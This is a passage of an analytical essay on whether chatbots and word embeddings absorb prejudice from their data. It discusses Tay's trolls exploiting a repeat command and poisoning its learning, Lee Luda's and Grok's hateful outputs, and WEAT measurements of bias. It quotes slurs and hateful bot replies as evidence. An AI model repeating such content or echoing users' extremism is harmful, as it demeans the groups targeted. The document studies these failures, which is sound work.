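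The sceptics aren't independent of each other either. Ottenheimer drew attention to the command, Thomas credited him and investigated further, and Ottenheimer then cited Thomas as proof. Their failure to find reuse is also weaker evidence because the records are incomplete. Microsoft had removed many of the worst tweets, and if Tay broke up a troll's sentence and mixed it with other material, nobody could easily recognise the pieces. Many reports don't help because they fit either account. In *To give AI the gift of gab*, Metz and Collins write that people realised they could coax Tay into vile remarks, which could describe dictation or teaching.

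Lee's apology slightly supports the sceptics. He promised to fix "the specific vulnerability that was exposed by the attack", which sounds more like a faulty command than a general tendency to learn from whoever is talking. But he also wrote that AI systems "feed off" both good and bad interactions with people, and a company embarrassed by its product might prefer to talk about attackers whatever the cause.

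The timing also gives reason to doubt that Tay learned quickly from abuse. The /pol/ users had been baiting it since 11:00, but by Thomas's reading of their posts, they had little success until someone found the command at 16:50. If talking to Tay had been enough to corrupt it, almost six hours of hostile conversation should have had some effect. Thomas relied on what the trolls chose to post, so he could have missed a gradual change. Still, the most likely account is that users dictated most of the worst tweets and Tay assembled a smaller number from text it already had. It may also have reused what trolls told it, but nobody has published a clear case.

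### Microsoft's responsibility

Microsoft accepted the blame, and Bryson praised it for doing so in *Bot authoring is not tool building* (2016). Bryson, one of the researchers behind the study of names, thinks that an AI system should never bear moral responsibility for what it does, and that powerful companies must set an example by accepting that responsibility themselves.

In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue that developers of software that learns from the public bear a special burden. Ordinary software stops changing when the company releases it, so someone on the team understands the code and can usually trace a fault to its cause. A learning program keeps changing after release, and often nobody can explain its behavior. Its developers cannot foresee exactly how it will go wrong, but they know that it might, so "ignorance of a program's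 future behavior is no excuse". On this view, Lee's explanation that Microsoft had overlooked one specific attack does not excuse the company, because every program of this type is open to attacks that its makers have not thought of.

They say Microsoft should have begun with volunteers and controlled what people could say to the bot. They also want laws to protect the public, and review boards like the ones that approve university research on human subjects. Developers would have to tell such a board what they did not know about their system, and do more testing and filtering than for ordinary software.

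The same paper argues that Microsoft's staff should have monitored Tay closely for at least its first 24 hours. The public would then have seen none of the offensive messages, and the trolls would have thought their attack had failed. This would have worked only if the staff had checked tweets before they went out. At 100 tweets a minute, ten people would have had six seconds for each one. That pace would probably have been exhausting, but Microsoft could have hired more people or slowed the bot down.

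If Tay's worst tweets came from a forgotten rule, the argument that its behavior was unpredictable is weak. Conventional testing should find a fixed command, and anyone who typed it before the release would have seen the problem. Thomas thinks Lee was wrong to blame the failure on Microsoft's poor preparation for trolls, because the company had more likely failed to check its own code for leftover features. Microsoft is responsible either way, but the remedy for a leftover command is to delete it, while a bot that learns from strangers needs supervision for as long as it runs. The longer trial period that Miller and colleagues recommend might have exposed either problem.

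### Hostile users and ordinary data

The dictated tweets are almost no evidence for or against the inheritance claim, because a command that copies text gains no ability from that text. They don't support the data-selection claim either, because Tay would have repeated the same slurs however carefully Microsoft had chosen its training data.

If MITRE is right that trolls poisoned Tay, the case supports a simple form of the data-selection claim, because Microsoft let strangers add to the training data without checking what they added. But like any case of poisoning, it would be poor evidence of what the bot would have learned from ordinary users.

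Zoë Quinn, a game developer whom Tay had insulted at another user's prompting, raised a fair objection to this distinction. According to IEEE Spectrum, she argued that Twitter was full of abuse, so a bot that learned to talk there would naturally learn some of it, and Microsoft should have planned for that. But the users trying to break Tay entered one input after another until it posted what they wanted, then published the method. People don't ordinarily do this, even on Twitter, so what those users typed is a poor sample of how they or anyone else normally talked.

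The replies that nobody dictated could in principle support the inheritance claim. Thomas links to a commentary, *TayAndYou - toxic before human contact*, which he summarises as a complaint about poor filtering of the original corpus. If the remark about Jenner came from public data that Microsoft had already cleaned and filtered, then Tay picked up a prejudice from fairly ordinary text despite an effort to keep it out, as the weak form of the claim predicts. The remark would not support the claim if a troll supplied it that afternoon.

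It is also unclear how common such replies were, because nobody has published a count. Journalists and trolls picked the known examples out of 96,000 tweets because they were shocking. IEEE Spectrum writes that a "troubling percentage" of Tay's messages were abusive, but it doesn't give the percentage or separate the dictated messages from the rest. Even a hundred undictated offensive tweets would have been about 0.1% of what Tay posted that day.

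## Chatbots trained on ordinary conversation

Tay is a poor test of what a chatbot learns from people because so many of its users were attacking it. A better test would be a chatbot that learned from people who didn't know they were teaching one, and then said something offensive to a user who wasn't trying to provoke it. The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda comes closest. Two older bots, which learned from their own users, show how much a chatbot's behavior depends on what its makers do with the conversations they collect.

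### Two bots that reused what people said to them

In 2014 Anthony Garvan released Bot or Not?, a game in which players chatted with a partner and guessed whether it was a person or a program. The bot kept phrases from its conversations and reused them with other players. After the game became popular on Reddit, Garvan tried it himself. He typed "Hi!" and the bot answered with a racial slur. According to NDTV, he then read comments about the game and found that some players had worked out how the bot learned, and that "a handful of people" had flooded it with racist messages.

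Garvan's bot picked up a phrase that one user had planted and later sent it to someone who had only said hello. Nobody has produced this kind of evidence for Tay. Garvan concluded from both bots that developers forget that data "still comes from the deeply flawed world we live in", but his own case supports a narrower lesson, because a few players had supplied the slurs on purpose. He at least partly fixed the problem by removing the slurs and changing the game so that it mildly trolled anyone who tried to put them back.

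Microsoft's XiaoIce also learned from its users, on a far larger scale. Microsoft launched it in China in May 2014 and, when apologizing for Tay two years later, cited it as a success with about 40 million users. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) puts the number at 660 million by July 2018 and explains how the bot worked. Microsoft first filled a database with paired messages and replies from social networks, forums and news comments. For each user message, the program retrieved up to 400 replies that people had given to similar messages, ranked them and sent the best. Later versions could also compose new sentences.

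After the launch, Microsoft added XiaoIce's own conversations to the store, which had grown by more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018. By then, about 70% of the bot's replies came from its earlier chats. But Microsoft filtered what went into the store, removing inappropriate content and keeping only replies that suited the character it had designed. Its staff also wrote safe replies for the bot to fall back on.

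Microsoft collected the conversations of millions of people and marked as undesirable anyone who swore, bullied or made inappropriate requests. Most of the people left were young women, so it made its chatbot XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who was "always reliable, sympathetic, affectionate".

XiaoIce is a good example for the data-selection claim, because it learned to chat from the ordinary internet and from its users, and filtering apparently kept out the worst of both. It is hard to know how well the filtering worked, because Zhou and colleagues, who all worked for Microsoft, report how long people chatted with XiaoIce but not how often it offended them. A filter for swearing and bullying would also let politer prejudice through. In one of the sample conversations they chose to print, XiaoIce asks a user, "Don't you girls all have a thing with the rogues?" This is a mild stereotype about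 women, though the user seemed to enjoy the remark.

### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, released the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. The bot wrote in the persona of a 20-year-old female student. More than 750,000 people tried it within three weeks. Scatter Lab suspended it on 11 January 2021, after complaints about its remarks on minorities and about where the company had got its data. Four days later, The Korea Times' *AI developer to discard data used in controversial 'female' chatbot* (2021) reported that Scatter Lab would throw away the data and the algorithms.

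Scatter Lab trained its chatbot Luda on private messages. The company ran an app called Science of Love, to which people submitted their chats with a partner on KakaoTalk, Korea's main messaging service, to find out how much affection the chats showed. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the country's privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab had trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of this app and a similar one. The company had also set aside 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, from which Luda picked its replies. Daum News' *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster* quotes the company as saying that an algorithm "finds the best responses depending on the context".

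When Luda said something hateful, it was probably sending a sentence that a young woman had once typed on her phone. Buaeri lists some of these replies in *"Les Dislike" "Black People Are Gross" AI 'Iruda' Faces Hate Speech Controversy*. Luda called lesbians "disgusting" and "creepy" and said Black people "look creepy". When a user asked what if someone was disabled, it answered, "They have no choice but to die".

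#### What users contributed

Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, denied that Luda's case was a repeat of Tay's. The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) quotes him as writing that Luda would "not immediately apply" users' conversations to its learning. The company planned to train Luda later on hostile messages marked as bad. If this is right, trolls could not have planted Luda's remarks about lesbians the way Garvan's players planted slurs. The regulator's description of a pool of old KakaoTalk messages fits Kim's account.

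Users could still steer a conversation. Luda remembered details from earlier in a chat, and members of male-dominated forums wrote guides to making it accept sexual commands. But the remarks about minorities took much less effort to get. Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* reports that Luda produced them when users mentioned "lesbian" or "pregnant woman" and asked for its opinion. Some of these users were surely hoping for a scandal, but the question could be answered without prejudice.

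Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, studied what users were trying to do in 639 screenshots of chats with Luda. The screenshots were posted on a fan forum between 1 and 8 January, before trolls arrived there in large numbers. In 49% of the chats, the researchers saw no sign that the user was testing the bot. In another 18%, users ran technical tests, such as making typing errors or repeating sentences. Users tested Luda's reaction to hate speech or sexual harassment in 8%, and tried to draw out its views on social issues in 11%.

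In some of these chats, Luda brought up the controversial subject itself with users who weren't testing it, and the astonished users then told the forum. The paper doesn't say how many such chats there were, but the number must be small, because only 61 chats dealt mainly with hate speech or social issues and many of those were tests. The forum can't show how often this happened to users in general, because people tend to share the conversations that surprised them.

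#### Whether the women meant it

Luda's program needed only to rate a sentence from an old chat as a good fit for the new conversation, so the sentence may have originally meant something else. A woman who wrote "they look creepy" could have been talking about insects. Korean sentences often leave out the subject, so Luda's answer about disabled people may have started as someone's gloomy remark about herself.

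This weakens the case that Luda passed on its writers' prejudice but doesn't eliminate it. The program had learned from billions of messages which replies suit which contexts, and it selected an expression of disgust as a suitable reply to a question about lesbians. But it might have selected the same reply for almost any noun, because "disgusting" is a natural answer to "what do you think of this?" Testing this would require asking Luda about many different groups, several times each, and counting all the answers, whereas the newspapers quoted only the shocking ones.

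#### What the company and the regulator found

In *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (채, 2021), an interview from that August, Kim said that Scatter Lab had tested Luda on about 2,000 people for six months and banned the biased and violent words that came up. The list of banned words turned out to be too short when some 820,000 people then used the bot.

A longer list of banned words would not have solved the problem either. "They look creepy" contains no word a company would want to ban, but it becomes hateful when it answers a question about Black people. Kim similarly said that "I don't like that person" may or may not be discriminatory, depending on the context. For the new version, three people would check the data for discrimination.

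The regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $93,000) in April 2021 for eight violations of privacy law, none of which concerned hate speech. Users had not properly agreed to let the company build a chatbot from their messages. Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, adds that the company had processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent and collected data from children under 14. The regulator also found that Scatter Lab had left names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages it trained the model on, so it is unlikely to have checked them for prejudice.

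Luda is better evidence than Tay for the weak form of the inheritance claim. Its makers trained it on messages between couples, which are about as ordinary as conversation gets. They may be more candid than public writing, because couples don't expect strangers to read them. The same messages gave Luda the natural style that made it popular.

A defender of the data-selection claim can rightly say that Scatter Lab should have cleaned its 100 million replies, as Microsoft did for XiaoIce. But the weak form already allows for such precautions.

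Scatter Lab released a second version in October 2022 that composed its own sentences instead of sending people's old messages. The company judged 99.56% of a random sample of its replies safe, according to Asia Economy's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*. Users also sent it more photos and took more screenshots of their chats, so they don't seem to have found the safer bot duller. This counts somewhat against the strong form of the inheritance claim, though the new version also used a newer method, which may have offset any loss in quality from the cleaning.

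Even when 99.56% of its replies are acceptable, a popular service still produces many bad ones. Oh reports that the first Luda had 80 million conversations within days of its release. If each had contained only one reply, a 0.44% failure rate would have meant about 350,000 bad replies.

### How much offensive language a chatbot picks up

The reports about Luda quote individual remarks but do not show how often it made them. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) measured how often simpler chatbots made such remarks in a laboratory, where nobody was trying to provoke them, in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*.

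They began with four large collections of dialogue that researchers often used as training data, drawn from Twitter, political discussions on Reddit, film scripts, and a chat channel for technical help with the Ubuntu operating system. A program by Davidson and colleagues flagged hate speech and offensive language. Another tool scored how slanted the wording was on a scale from 0 to 3. The averages were all below 0.2, and the scores varied so much within each collection that they are hard to interpret.

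Then they trained two common dialogue models, HRED and VHRED, on the Twitter collection. They gave the models the beginnings of other Twitter conversations and ran the same tools on roughly 750,000 replies for each model and setting.

| Source of the messages | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit politics | 2.38% | 4.50% |
| Film scripts | 0.66% | 2.28% |
| Twitter | 0.63% | 3.63% |
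| Ubuntu technical help | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| HRED, random sampling | 0.65% | 4.06% |
| VHRED, random sampling | 0.47% | 3.60% |
| HRED, likeliest reply | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| VHRED, likeliest reply | 0.06% | 0.48% |

A dialogue model gives every possible next word a probability. When the researchers had the models choose words at random according to these probabilities, the replies were about as offensive as Twitter. So the models had learned to use offensive language about as often as people did, without trolls teaching them to.

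When the researchers had the same models search for the most likely reply instead, offensive language fell by a factor of 19 for HRED and 7.5 for VHRED, presumably because the most likely reply to most messages is bland. The training data had not changed, so the designers' choice of how to pick the words explains the difference, and the inheritance and data-selection claims do not.

The rates depend on the accuracy of the program that marked the messages. It wrongly marked talk of "killing" a process, programmers' term for stopping a program, as hate speech, so the researchers had to correct the Ubuntu figures. Much of what it marked as offensive may also have been plain swearing, which doesn't necessarily involve prejudice.

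Offensive language was 28 times as common on Twitter as in the Ubuntu channel, a gap too large for such errors to explain. This seems to support the data-selection claim, since a chatbot that learned only from the Ubuntu channel would probably be very polite. But it would have little to talk about except Ubuntu. A company that wants a companion like XiaoIce or Luda needs conversations about love, family and other people. It can filter these conversations but can't easily avoid them, even though they are where people express their prejudices.

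### Starting offensive talk and going along with it

A program that checks each message on its own will miss replies like Luda's "they look creepy", or "I agree with you!" in answer to a racist rant. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes between a chatbot that produces harmful content itself (the instigator or Tay effect) and one that goes along with a user's harmful content (the yea-sayer or Eliza effect). Eliza was a 1960s chatbot that rephrased people's statements back to them.

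Zo, a chatbot Microsoft released after Tay, has been cited as an example of a yea-sayer. When researchers told Zo that women exaggerate the problems they have at work, it replied, "Heck women:(". Zo had not raised the subject, and it might never have said anything about women unless a user did first.

Tay is an odd name for the instigator effect, in which a bot introduces harmful content itself, since users dictated most of Tay's worst tweets. Luda is a better example. Dinan and colleagues mention Luda together with Tay as a bot that users could provoke into unsafe replies. But a user who asked Luda for its opinion of lesbians had not said anything hateful, and Luda's answer introduced the hate. In other chats Luda was a yea-sayer, and Cho and colleagues found that it often seemed to enjoy users' sexual harassment.

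The two faults respond differently to better data. Dinan and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Cercas Curry and Rieser, who trained a simple model on filtered conversations. The model produced less offensive language of its own, but when users abused it, it still gave replies that could pass for flirting, and sometimes it insulted them back. The same study estimated that between 5 and 30% of what users say to chatbots is abusive.

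A chatbot could even learn to be a yea-sayer from conversations with no prejudice in them. Friends mostly agree with each other when they chat, and a program that learns to agree will also agree with a bigot. Agreeableness is usually harmless, and the conversations contain no offensive sentences for a filter to remove. Dinan and colleagues conclude that a chatbot has to recognise when a conversation has become unsafe and respond appropriately, for instance by consulting a human expert.

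### Grok's instructions

Developers can also tell a chatbot to go along with its users. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Many people compared Grok with Tay. Grok is a large language model whose output depends on both its training data and written instructions that its developers can change at any time.

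In an apology four days later, xAI blamed an update that had restored some old instructions for 16 hours. Under these instructions, Grok was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and was to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. xAI said the instructions led Grok to echo extremist posts in order to be engaging.

The instructions contained nothing about Jews or Hitler, so Grok must have got that material from its training data or from the posts it was answering. But xAI said the fault was separate from the underlying language model, which implies the same model would have answered differently under other instructions. If so, Grok's training made the antisemitic posts possible, the instructions brought them out, and either better training data or different instructions could have prevented them. This explanation is also convenient for xAI, since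 a few lines of instructions are much easier to replace than a model.

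## How word embeddings pick up gender and racial associations

A word embedding is a table with a row of numbers for each word. It contains no sentences to repeat, whereas Lee Luda could call lesbians disgusting because somebody had once typed a sentence with that word in it. Nobody labels which words are pleasant or which jobs women do for the program that builds the table. The tables that researchers examined in 2016 still placed "nurse" nearer to "she" than to "he", and placed European-American names nearer than African-American names to pleasant words.

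### From a corpus to vectors

Linguists noticed in the 1950s that words with similar meanings tend to turn up in similar surroundings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with "ongchoi", a word that few English speakers know. If you read that ongchoi is delicious with garlic and superb over rice, and you have seen people write the same about spinach and chard, you can guess that it is a leafy green. (It is water spinach.)

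A program can make the same guess by counting. It goes through the corpus word by word and notes which other words stand nearby, for instance within four words on either side. This span is the context window. The result is a huge table with a row for every word and a column for every possible neighbour. Here are some of the counts that Jurafsky and Martin give for Wikipedia:

| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
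|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is a vector, and the similarity of two vectors is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is the sum of the column-by-column products of the two rows, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A cosine of 1 means the two rows have the same proportions, and a cosine of 0 means they have nothing in common. In these five columns, "cherry" and "strawberry" have a cosine of 0.97, even though "pie" appears near "cherry" seven times as often, because the cosine depends on the proportions of the counts, not their size. The cosine of "cherry" and "digital" is 0.02.

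Rows of raw counts are tens of thousands of numbers long and consist mostly of zeros. An embedding squeezes each of them into a few hundred numbers, none of which means anything by itself. One of the two best-known methods is GloVe, which Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, developed at Stanford. It starts from the counts and looks for short vectors that fit this equation as well as possible for every pair of words that occur together:

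vector of the word · vector of the neighbour + a + b ≈ log(number of times they occur together)

The dot means multiplying the vectors number by number and adding the products. The adjustments a and b are single numbers, one for each word, that account for how common the word is overall. With so few numbers per word, the equation can't hold exactly for every pair, so the program makes the squared errors as small as it can. It gives less weight to pairs that occur fewer than 100 times, because low counts are partly due to chance.

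The logarithm is there because ratios are more informative than counts. In a corpus of 6 billion words, Pennington and colleagues found that "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" was about 12 times as likely to appear near "steam". "Water" and "fashion" were about equally likely near both, so they don't help tell ice from steam. Taking logarithms turns a ratio between counts into a difference between vectors. The difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam" is therefore related to being solid rather than gaseous, and the difference between "she" and "he" is related to what people write about women rather than men.

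The other well-known method, word2vec, learns by predicting a missing word from its neighbours. *Speciesism in everyday language* gives the example "please put the ____ on the table", where the program has to predict "knife". A variant called skip-gram does the reverse, predicting the neighbours from the word. After each prediction, the program adjusts the vectors slightly to make the right answer more probable. "Fork" fits the same gap as "knife", so the two words end up with similar vectors. *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) describes the vectors of words with similar contexts as converging.

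The two methods have much in common. *A Survey Of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Models* (2017) cites Levy and Goldberg's finding that the usual form of word2vec in effect also compresses a table, which records how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. Both methods therefore learn about women, men and people with particular names only from the words that writers use near mentions of them.

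### Why "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male"

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) explains why counting phrases isn't enough to find a stereotype. "Male nurse" is several times as common as "female nurse", and "female quarterback" is many times as common as "male quarterback". Anyone who relied on these counts would conclude that nursing is more masculine than playing quarterback. Writers leave out what their readers will assume, so they mention a nurse's sex mostly when the nurse is a man.

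In the embedding, "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male". Two words get similar vectors when they share many neighbours, whether or not they often appear next to each other. If sentences about nurses often contain "she" and "her", and sentences with the word "female" do too, the vectors of "nurse" and "female" will be similar even if the phrase "female nurse" never occurs. Researchers call shared neighbours a second-order pattern, and the number of times two words occur together a first-order one. The phrase "male nurse" has the opposite effect, but "male" is only one of the thousands of words that appear near "nurse".

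Embeddings also reflect first-order patterns, meaning which words appear near each other. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the word "male" lies on the female side of the line they used to measure gender, though not as far along it as "female". They speculate that one reason may be phrases like "male nurse".

Much of the information about word associations is in second-order patterns, meaning similarities between the contexts in which words appear. Caliskan and colleagues mention pilot experiments on free word associations in which raw co-occurrence gave much weaker results than embeddings.

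This makes prejudice in a corpus harder to remove than the data-selection claim might suggest. An editor could delete every sentence that says nursing is a job for women, and the association would probably survive, because sentences that are unobjectionable on their own, such as "The nurse said she would be back at six", also produce it. Scatter Lab had a similar problem with its list of banned words, but it could at least have read Luda's replies and removed the hateful ones.

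### The Implicit Association Test

To show that embeddings contain the same associations as people, Caliskan and colleagues measured human associations with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. The subject sorts words as quickly as possible with two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share the other key with unpleasant words. Another round swaps these pairings. Most people are slower in that round, presumably because they have to work against an association they already have.

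The result is an effect size called Cohen's d. It is the difference between the average reaction times in the two arrangements, on a logarithmic scale, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the times vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In a test with 32 subjects, Greenwald and colleagues found an effect size of 1.35 for flowers and insects. In another with 26 subjects, they found that European-American names were easier to pair with pleasant words than African-American names were, with an effect size of 1.17.

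### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures associations using the cosines between word vectors, in place of the reaction times used to test people. It takes two lists of target words, such as technical jobs (X) and caring or clerical jobs (Y), and two lists of attribute words, such as male words (A) and female words (B). It uses lists because most words have several meanings, and a whole list is less sensitive to the oddities of a single word.

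The test begins by giving each target word w a score:

s(w, A, B) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B

A positive score means that the word is closer to A. The test statistic compares the two target lists:

s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of the scores in X − sum of the scores in Y

The effect size is similar, but uses averages and takes account of how much the scores vary:

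effect size = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) ÷ standard deviation of all the scores in X and Y

In an invented example, "engineer" has a score of 0.12 and "programmer" 0.08, with a mean of 0.10. "Nurse" has −0.18 and "librarian" −0.10, with a mean of −0.14. Dividing the difference between the means, 0.24, by the standard deviation of all four scores, about 0.124, gives an effect size of about 1.93. The test statistic is the difference between the two pairs' sums, 0.20 − (−0.28) = 0.48.

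An effect size of 1.93 looks enormous, but four words could easily fall into this pattern by luck. To find out how easily, the test divides the target words into two equal groups in every possible way and checks how often the statistic comes out at least as large as the real one. The proportion of such divisions is the p-value. (In one passage, Caliskan and colleagues describe this as shuffling the attribute words, but their formula shuffles the targets.) Four words allow only six divisions:

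| Group X | Group Y | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| engineer, programmer | nurse, librarian | 0.48 |
| engineer, librarian | programmer, nurse | 0.12 |
| programmer, librarian | engineer, nurse | 0.04 |
| engineer, nurse | programmer, librarian | −0.04 |
| programmer, nurse | engineer, librarian | −0.12 |
| nurse, librarian | engineer, programmer | −0.48 |

The real division gives the highest of the six values, so the p-value is one in six, or about 0.17. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05 to call a result significant. More extreme scores would not lower the p-value, because the real division already ranks first. With four words in each group there are 70 divisions, so the p-value could be as low as 0.014.

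Caliskan and colleagues estimated the p-value instead of counting every division. *Supplementary Materials for: On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* reports, based on their replication files, that they drew 100,000 random divisions, fitted a normal curve to the results, and read the p-value off its tail. For the four invented scores, this shortcut gives about 0.047, which would count as significant even though the exact answer is 0.17. The shortcut is much safer with longer lists. The shortest target lists in the published tests had six words each, which allows 924 divisions, and most had at least eight words.

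They also calculated the standard deviation slightly differently, dividing by one less than the number of words. This would reduce the effect size in the example from 1.93 to 1.67, but it makes almost no difference with the 64 names in their main test of race.

### What the test found

Caliskan and colleagues used a ready-made GloVe table rather than training their own embedding, so that no one could suspect them of choosing settings that produced the result, and because developers were using the same tables in real products. Stanford NLP, the research group behind GloVe, had trained the table on 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) from a crawl of the web, with a ten-word window. It has 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million words, and the group still offers it as a two-gigabyte download.

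They selected IATs that dealt with general attitudes in society and came with usable word lists. They then repeated their tests on a word2vec table that Google had trained on about 100 billion words of news. These are the effect sizes:

| Targets | Attributes | People | GloVe, web text | word2vec, Google News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
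| Musical instruments / weapons | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European-American / African-American names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| The same, names from a résumé experiment | pleasant / unpleasant | – | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| The same, shorter attribute lists | pleasant / unpleasant | – | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Male / female names | career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
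| Mathematics / arts | male / female words | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science / arts | male / female words | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental / physical disease | temporary / permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young / old people's names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

Every association they tested appeared in the web text, and all but one appeared in the news.

Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicants' names. Applicants with European-American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. Caliskan and colleagues found that these names are also closer to pleasant words and took this as further evidence that implicit bias helps explain the employers' choices. This is fairly weak evidence, because it shows only that web text contains an association that could have influenced employers.

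Words about crime and poverty can't fully explain the result about race. The original list of unpleasant words includes "jail" and "poverty", so even a text that protests against the jailing of Black Americans could bring their names closer to the unpleasant list. The shorter list has neither word, only "agony", "terrible", "horrible", "nasty", "evil", "war", "awful" and "failure", and the effect size in the web text was still 1.28. The effect fell more in the news vectors, from 1.24 to 0.72, so words about crime and poverty may explain part of the result.

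The main result for race was also much weaker in the news text, at 0.58 compared with 1.41 in the web text. Caliskan and colleagues think this is because many of the names are rare in the smaller news corpus, which makes their vectors less reliable. Even in the web text, they had to drop 18 of the 50 African-American names for being too rare, along with 18 European-American names picked at random to keep the lists equal. Journalists may also write differently from other people about people with these names. We can't tell from this comparison, because the researchers changed the corpus and the method at the same time.

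#### The preprint and the published article

The preprint and the *Science* version of Caliskan and colleagues' paper report the same effect sizes for the web text but differ in some details about the human studies. The preprint reports 83 subjects for the IAT on science and arts and a p-value of 10⁻⁶ for the original IAT on race. The journal version reports 91 subjects and a p-value of 10⁻⁵.

In their preprint, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan reported significant effects in all the tests on Google News vectors. They corrected this in the supplement to the *Science* article, where they reported that the test on young and old people's names had failed, with an effect size of −0.08. In a later update to a blog post about the draft, Bryson (2016) called the *Science* article "way better and more accurate".

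Even the more cautious *Science* version says that a system which learns enough language to understand and produce it "will also acquire historic cultural associations", some of them objectionable. This is close to the strong form of the inheritance claim, which the tests don't establish. The tests show what two existing methods learned from two ordinary corpora, which is good evidence for the weak form.

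#### Why the numbers are not comparable with human ones

Caliskan and colleagues warn against directly comparing the IAT and WEAT effect sizes in the table. The WEAT figure for careers, 1.81, is about two and a half times the IAT figure, 0.72, but this does not mean that web text is two and a half times as sexist about careers as people are. The standard deviation reflects variation in reaction times in the IAT, but variation in word scores in the WEAT, where the "subjects" are words. An embedding merges the text of everyone who contributed to the corpus into one set of vectors, so it contains no information about how much those people differed from each other. They were also not a representative sample of any population.

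The WEAT's effect size also can't go above 2 when the target lists are equally long, whereas Cohen's d has no upper limit. A value of 1.81 means that the scores of male and female names hardly overlap, but the gap between them may still be small. If every score in the engineer and nurse example were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.93.

### Occupations and the share of women in them

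Some of these associations are accurate. Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupation names by how much closer each was to female words than to male words, and compared the scores with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. The correlation was 0.90. They scored 50 first names used by both men and women, such as Kelly and Jamie, in the same way, and the correlation with the percentage of women among people with each name was 0.84. This correlation may be slightly lower because the census data on names came from 1990.

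The Word Embedding Factual Association Test is a variant of the WEAT in which each word has its own score, and the researchers look for a relationship between the scores and a fact about the world. Because the vectors are for single words, the researchers had to shorten "chemical engineer" to "engineer", and they dropped occupations that they could not shorten in this way.

Bryson described the vectors as "90% correlated" with the proportion of women. A correlation of 0.90 means that the share of women accounts for about 81% of the variation in the scores, which is still a very close match for a program that was never given labour statistics.

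### The gender direction and the analogies

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked on the Google News vectors at the same time. They expected readers to hope that the news articles would contain little sexism, because many of the writers are professional journalists. A developer looking for a respectable corpus in 2016 might well have chosen Google News.

In word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". A program can therefore use arithmetic to answer the question "man is to king as woman is to what?" The same arithmetic gives "homemaker" for "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" and "nurse" for "father is to doctor as mother is to what?"

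To find such cases systematically, the researchers searched for word pairs whose difference points in nearly the same direction as the difference between "she" and "he". The two words also had to be fairly close to each other, so that the pair made sense. The search produced pairs such as "queen" and "king" or "convent" and "monastery", but also "sewing" and "carpentry", "nurse" and "surgeon", and "cupcakes" and "pizzas".

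Ten American crowd workers judged each of 150 such analogies. At least half of the workers rated 72 of the analogies as appropriate and 29 as reflecting a gender stereotype. The search was designed to return only pairs of different words, so it could not produce "he is to doctor as she is to doctor", and the stereotyped pairs are therefore weaker evidence of bias than they seem.

The measurements on occupations don't have this problem. For each occupation, the researchers calculated how far its vector lies towards "she" or "he". "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" came out as the most female, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" as the most male. Crowd workers had separately rated how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. Their ranking had a moderate correlation of 0.51 with the ranking from the vectors, and many occupations were placed differently in the two. When the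 researchers repeated the measurement on GloVe vectors trained on web text, the resulting ranking had a much higher correlation of 0.81 with the one from the original vectors.

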